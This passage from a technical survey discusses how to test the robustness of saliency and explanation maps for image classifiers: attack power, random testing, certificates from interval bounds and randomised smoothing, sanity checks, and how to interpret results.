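In practice, explanations and classifications often become more robust together. In tests by Huang and colleagues, adversarial training made explanation maps hardest to change. Their attack queries the model without using its gradients, so the result cannot be explained by gradients that are useless to an attacker. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) cites studies in which models that resisted attacks on explanations also tended to resist attacks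 on labels. Its own experiments use TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under perturbation. TRADES could make explanations more robust, but it only sometimes made classification more robust too.

The R2ET experiments give evidence against the link. Under the ranking attack, adversarial training lowered the top-k intersection on four of the seven datasets, with the largest drop on Adult. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that adversarial training often makes an image classifier's features easier for people to interpret, but that it lacks this benefit on other kinds of data, where it can make explanations less faithful. This could be related to the drop on Adult, although faithfulness and resistance to attack are different properties.

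On CIFAR-10, the results of the R2ET experiments directly conflict with those of Huang and colleagues. The two sets of experiments used different networks, and the R2ET experiments used a faster form of adversarial training and probably a far smaller attack budget. The R2ET experiments also measured top-k intersection, while Huang and colleagues measured Pearson correlation. A penalty on large derivatives can stabilize a map's overall pattern but still leave many scores close together around rank $k$, where small changes swap their order. A tester who knows only that a model's predictions are robust still has to attack its explanations, using the measure that matters to the people who rely on them.

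## Judging what a failed attack says about an explanation

After an attack fails, a changed input that meets the success criterion may still exist within the perturbation budget. The chance of this depends on the attack's power, which is how often the attack finds such an input when one exists.

Suppose 80 of 100 comparable inputs have a solution. An attack with a power of 90% finds one for 72 of them. It fails on the other 8 and on the 20 inputs without a solution, so 8 of its 28 failures (29%) are on inputs that have a solution. An attack with a power of 50% fails on 60 inputs, 40 of which (67%) have one.

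If $s$ is the share of comparable inputs with a solution and $q$ is the power, then

$$P(\text{solution exists} \mid \text{attack failed}) = \frac{s(1-q)}{s(1-q) + (1-s)}.$$

A failure multiplies the odds that a solution exists by $1-q$, where $q$ is the power of the attack. If the odds start at 4 to 1, a failure at 90% power lowers them to 0.4 to 1, while a failure at zero power leaves them unchanged, however long the search ran. The formula has no term for false successes because the tester can check every success on the original model.

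A tester rarely knows $s$ but knows the success rate $r$ on comparable inputs. Since $r = sq$, the share with a solution is $r/q$. A success rate of 72% and a power of 90% give the 80% used above. If the power is really 75%, the same success rate means that 96% of the inputs have a solution, including 86% of those on which the attack failed. A tester who misjudges the power can therefore mistake strong evidence against robustness for evidence of it.

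A second attack helps only if it finds solutions that the first one missed. Two independent attacks with a power of 50% each have a combined power of 75%, which lowers the 67% to 50%. If both miss the same inputs, the figure stays at 67%. Restarts of one attack on the same bad softplus copy are likely to fail on the same inputs.

### Measuring the attack's power

The planted ReLU unit described earlier lets a tester estimate the attack's power directly. If the tester plants a solution in each of 100 images and the attack finds 90, the 95% interval for the power is about 83% to 94%. With $s = 80\%$, the probability that a failed attack missed an existing solution is then between 18% and 41%.

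That interval covers only sampling error. A planted solution may be easier to find than a natural one, because a single unit gives the search one clear direction, while a natural solution may require crossing many kinks near the boundary with another class. The tester should plant solutions of varying difficulty, for example by moving the unit's threshold closer to the budget. The test should also include any other checks the deployed system runs. Zimmermann and colleagues have a version of their test for models with a detector for manipulated inputs.

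Natural solutions that another attack has found are a useful second source. If a query-only search has found solutions for 60 images, and a white-box attack that starts from scratch succeeds on 45 of them, the white-box attack's estimated power is 75%. This estimate is probably too high, because both attacks tend to find the easy solutions.

For small networks, a solver can find the smallest perturbation that makes an attack succeed. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification to do this for attacks on labels, then compared the result with the perturbation that an existing attack had found. On a small MNIST model, the attack's perturbation was within 12% of the smallest possible size. If this margin held for every input, a failure at budget $\varepsilon$ would rule out successful perturbations smaller than about $0.89\,\varepsilon$. The solver is slow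 and does not scale to large networks (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019), so an attack that comes close to the minimum on a small network may not do so on the model under test.

### What random testing can rule out

For random testing, the power follows from a formula. If a share $p$ of the allowed inputs is misleading, $n$ random draws hit at least one with probability

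$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of inputs are misleading, 300 independent random draws have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A tester who finds none in 300 draws can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of inputs drawn in the same way are misleading.

A failed random search gives practically no information about the worst case. If one allowed input in a billion is misleading, 300 draws have about a 3 in 10 million chance of hitting one. The probability that a misleading input exists then stays at practically 80% after the search fails, even though an attack that uses derivatives might find one in seconds. Random draws are much more effective in the max example, but that function has only two features. There, 1.4% of the inputs within a budget of 0.006 give the swapped map, so 300 draws have about a 98% chance of hitting one.

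### Certificates from interval bounds

A certificate removes the need to estimate an attack's power, because it covers every input within the perturbation budget. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) computes one for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The method replaces each feature with an interval, such as 0.50 ± 0.025, and carries the intervals forward through the network to bound the value of every unit. A backward pass with intervals then bounds every derivative.

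For example, for the max function at (1.00, 0.99) with a budget of 0.004, the ReLU unit's input is between 0.002 and 0.018. The unit is always active, so its slope is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere within the budget. With a budget of 0.006, the input is between −0.002 and 0.022. The slope could be anything from 0 to 1, so the method can only place each of the two scores between 0 and 1.

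To rule out a targeted attack, Wicker and colleagues take the map within these bounds that is closest to the target. If this map misses the target by more than the threshold, no attack can succeed. For an untargeted attack, they take the map furthest from the original and check that it is still close enough. A similar check works for top-k intersection. If the lowest possible score among the original top k features exceeds the highest possible score of every other feature, the top k cannot change.

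The bounds are valid but can be loose. With the budget of 0.006, they allow the map (0.5, 0.5), which the max function cannot produce, so they cannot rule out an attack that aims for it. This happens because the method treats the two scores as unrelated, although they always add up to 1. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer. The method also covers inputs that an attack could not use because their label changes.

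For this reason, certificates mostly require a specially trained network. Wicker and colleagues add the total width of the intervals to the training loss, which pushes the network towards a linear function near each training input. On MNIST, accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 of budget used in training. On three sets of small medical images, it fell by 3% for chest X-rays, 5% for skin images and 20% for blood cells.

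One of the fully connected MNIST networks has a certificate for a budget of 1.0, the whole range of pixel values, so no image can move its explanation map into a corner. The certificate covers only these corner targets, and the map could still change in other ways.

Wicker and colleagues' ordinarily trained chest X-ray network resisted their targeted attacks well, but they could not certify its robustness. The attack may have missed solutions, or the bounds may have been too loose to prove that none existed. The two results do not show which is more likely. Mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, could in principle resolve this, but Wicker and colleagues note that it requires exponentially more computation. On very small networks, it could also provide test cases for measuring an attack's power.

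### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing doesn't require access to the network's internals. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi apply it to a variant of SmoothGrad. For each noisy copy of the image, they mark the highest-scoring features with 1 and all others with 0. A feature's final score is the share of copies in which it is marked 1.

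A small shift of the image can change these shares only slightly, because the noise around the original image and the noise around the shifted one overlap almost completely. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\rho$ the largest allowed Euclidean length of the perturbation. If $\bar h_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th highest score and

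$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]},$$

then at least $i$ of the top $K$ features stay in the top $K$. The factor of 2 is there because one score can fall while the other rises.

For example, with $\rho = 0.03$, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $K = 1{,}000$, no allowed perturbation can push more than 200 features out of the top 1,000 if the 800th feature has a 1 in 90% of the copies and the 1,200th has a 1 in at most 81%. Pushing out more than 200 would require at least one feature ranked below 1,200 to overtake one of the original top 800.

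The tester estimates the scores from a limited number of copies and must allow for error. With 8,192 copies of a 224×224 colour image, the 81% in the example falls to 73%. With the usual 50 copies, the two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 even for a tiny perturbation, so the certificate would be useless. For ordinary SmoothGrad, with scores scaled between 0 and 1, the certificates were almost useless even with 8,192 copies. Levine and colleagues introduced the variant with ones and zeros for this reason, and its guarantee does not extend to the ordinary method.

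Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They also mark the top $K$ per cent of pixels in every noisy copy. If a pixel is in the top group in more than 75% of the copies, with allowance for sampling error, they certify it as important. If it is outside the group in more than 75%, they certify it as unimportant. Otherwise they make no claim about it. The certified radius is

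$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10.$$

In a test of 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet models, LRP had the most certified pixels among the methods that work backwards through the network, for maps at the level of the input pixels. RISE, which masks random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, had even more. Plain gradients and integrated gradients had almost none. The ranking of most of their pixels varies too much under noise for a certificate, but this does not prove that an attack on them would succeed.

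The share of certified pixels can be misleading when $K$ is small. In a map of purely random scores, each pixel would fall outside the top 10% in about 90% of the copies, so with enough copies the method would certify every pixel as unimportant. A tester should therefore report the pixels certified as important separately.

| | Wicker and colleagues | Levine and colleagues | Anani and colleagues |
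|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Gradient of the loss | SmoothGrad with ones and zeros | Smoothed version of any map, with ones and zeros |
| What they prove | Limits for every derivative | Minimum overlap of the top K | Which pixels stay in or out of the top K% |
| Certainty | Complete | 95% | 99.9% |
| Budget, 0-to-1 scale | 0.025 per colour value (medical images) | Euclidean length 0.03 | Euclidean length 0.10 |
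| Networks | Small, without pooling or batch normalisation | ResNet-50 | Five ImageNet models, including a transformer |
| Cost per image | About four forward passes | 8,192 gradient maps | 100 maps |

(A single RISE map uses 6,000 masks, so certifying one takes 600,000 forward passes.)

The budgets for the two smoothing methods are tiny. A perturbation of length 0.10, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, changes each colour value by about 0.07 on the 0-to-255 scale, which rounding would remove. The attacks with $\varepsilon = 8$ can reach a length of 12.2. To certify that length with the same 75% rule, Anani and colleagues would need noise with a standard deviation 18 times the colour range, which would leave nothing of the image. Wicker and colleagues' budget of 0.025 is about 6 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is much closer to that of real attacks, but they could not certify networks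 as large as VGG16. None of these certificates covers a standard ImageNet network at the budgets that attackers use.

### A robust map can be uninformative

A method that gives every input the same map is robust but useless, and Anani and colleagues found two that come close. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, computed at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18, gave nearly the same grid pattern for every image. These maps had among the highest shares of certified pixels. But when Anani and colleagues combined four images of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the map fell on the image of the class in question, neither method did better than chance.

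Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for such cases in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the model randomisation test, the tester replaces the trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. The weights can be randomised all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in one layer at a time. For a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes with the weights, as it should. In the data randomisation test, the tester trains a second model on the same images with shuffled labels. If the two models produce similar maps, the maps cannot reflect what the original model learned about the labels.

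*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that guided backpropagation failed these tests because its maps did not depend on the model's parameters or training data. This may partly explain why attackers found its maps hard to steer on VGG16 and MobileNet.

However, the outcome of a randomisation test can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and another the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random model. A failed randomisation test is therefore a reason to test the method further on images where the relevant part is known.

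Attack results are easier to interpret next to randomisation results on the same scale. If a map keeps a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the original under attack but drops to 0.1 when the model's weights are randomised, its stability under attack is informative. It is much less informative if the correlation is still 0.88 with random weights, because the map hardly depends on the model.

Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. The deletion test described earlier goes further, as does the insertion test, which adds the highest-scored pixels to an empty image. But in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) built maps that scored well on both tests even though they found the maps mostly incomprehensible. On ResNet-101, these maps had an insertion score of 0.84, compared with 0.69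 for Grad-CAM, and a better deletion score too.

They conclude that people need to judge the maps. This doesn't follow if the goal is faithfulness, because a faithful map of a model that relies on strange features would also look strange. Their method builds its maps from the effect of masking parts of the image, which is close to what deletion measures. The grid patterns on ResNet-18 are better evidence against deletion tests. Removing the pixels they highlight made the model's confidence drop steeply, although the patterns did not identify the right image. Anani and colleagues suspect that the deletion itself disrupted the prediction.

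### Robustness measured on inputs with similar outputs

Kiourti and colleagues (December 2025) argue that most robustness tests mix up the weaknesses of the explanation method with those of the network. A slightly changed image may look the same to a person but produce a very different output, and then the map should change. They therefore count an input $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - \tilde x\|_2 \le \rho,$$

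where $F_y$ is the score of the predicted class before the softmax. Their robustness measure is the average Euclidean distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such inputs, so lower values are better.

They train a separate generative adversarial network for each image to produce similar inputs. In each network, a generator creates images from random numbers and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The only "real" images are about 1,500 copies of the original, so the generator learns to produce close variants of it. Further loss terms control the class and the score. Training takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

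Kiourti and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, using one accurate and one poorly trained model for each dataset. Their robustness measure ranked the methods in the same order for both models, while an older measure based on nearby training images did not. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, their measure of faithfulness. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher fidelity. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity.

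Part of this pattern could come from the measures. Fidelity is the correlation between the total score of a group of features and the fall in the output when the tester replaces those features with a baseline. This measure favours methods whose scores are contributions to the output. In the earlier investor example, removing the first investment lowers the predicted capital by 1,050, and removing the second lowers it by 500. Gradient times input gives these same scores, so its correlation is 1. The plain gradient gives 1.05 and 10, so its correlation is −1, although that map is also correct. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, so it has the same disadvantage.

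The robustness measure depends on the size of the scores. Dividing all of a method's scores by ten would also divide the measured distance by ten. Averaging can make SmoothGrad's scores smaller because gradients with opposite signs cancel, so some of its apparent robustness may come from these smaller scores.

The condition on the outputs is also loose. In the published examples $\delta$ is 5, and a fall of 5 in the score lowers the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150 if the other scores stay the same. The printed loss term for the output penalises images whose score falls by less than $\delta$, which is the opposite of what the definition requires. This may be a misprint, because Kiourti and colleagues report that the generated images stayed within $\delta$. The measure averages over generated images, so a method can do well on it and still be easy to attack.

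Robustness and usefulness have also gone together in some cases. Wicker and colleagues biased the labels in two financial datasets so that the trained models would rely on a sensitive attribute such as gender. This attribute received a larger share of the total gradient score after training with their interval penalty than after other kinds of training. They think this is because the models were more nearly linear. A trade-off is therefore not inevitable, but a tester has to measure both.

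### What a successful attack discredits

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that their successful attacks do not show that the explanation methods are broken, because the gradient is correct at both the original and the perturbed input and the fragility lies in the network.

This defends the gradient but not the way people use it. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a clinician who sees a highlighted region and looks for similar features in other patients. They also say users often read a map as causal, as if the tumour were malignant because of the highlighted region. Sarpong and Commey call this confusion of attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

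The max function shows how a correct map can mislead. At (1.00, 0.99), the second feature has a score of zero, but raising it by 0.02 raises the output by 0.01, so a user would be wrong to conclude that it doesn't matter. The map is correct only for changes of less than 0.01. An attack that succeeds within a small budget shows that the user cannot rely on the map even for inputs that look identical.

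A tester can find out whether the network or the explanation method is responsible by slightly changing the highlighted features at both inputs and measuring the output. If the model responds to different features at the two inputs, as the max function does, the network is fragile. If it responds to the same features at both, the map changed even though the model's response did not, and the method is responsible.

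Some cases depend on both the network and the explanation method. In the max example, the baseline determines whether the integrated gradients map swaps, and the way the network computes the maximum determines whether the LRP map jumps. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that attributions have meaning only relative to assumptions such as the baseline, so an attack result applies to one network with one method and its settings.

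| Outcome | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Attack fails, power unknown | This search found no solution. The result gives no probability that the map is robust. |
| Attack with 90% power fails, and 80% of comparable inputs have a solution | A solution still exists with a probability of about 29%. |
| 300 random inputs, none misleading | Fewer than about 1% of inputs drawn in this way are misleading (95% confidence). The worst case remains unknown. |
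| Certificate succeeds | No input within the budget changes the map by more than the stated amount, subject to the certificate's confidence level. Larger budgets and other explanation methods remain untested. |
| Attack and certificate both fail | Undecided. Either the search is too weak or the bounds are too loose. |
| Map resists attack but also stays the same with random weights | The map is stable, but there is no evidence that it reflects what the model learned. |
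| Map resists attack and passes randomisation and faithfulness tests | The map is a reasonable guide to the model within the tested budget, as far as the attack's power and the quality of those tests allow. |
| Attack succeeds, and the model responds to different features at the two inputs | The network is fragile. Each map may be correct for its own input, but users should not generalise from either. |
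| Attack succeeds, and the model responds to the same features at both inputs | The explanation method, with these settings, is unreliable for this model. |
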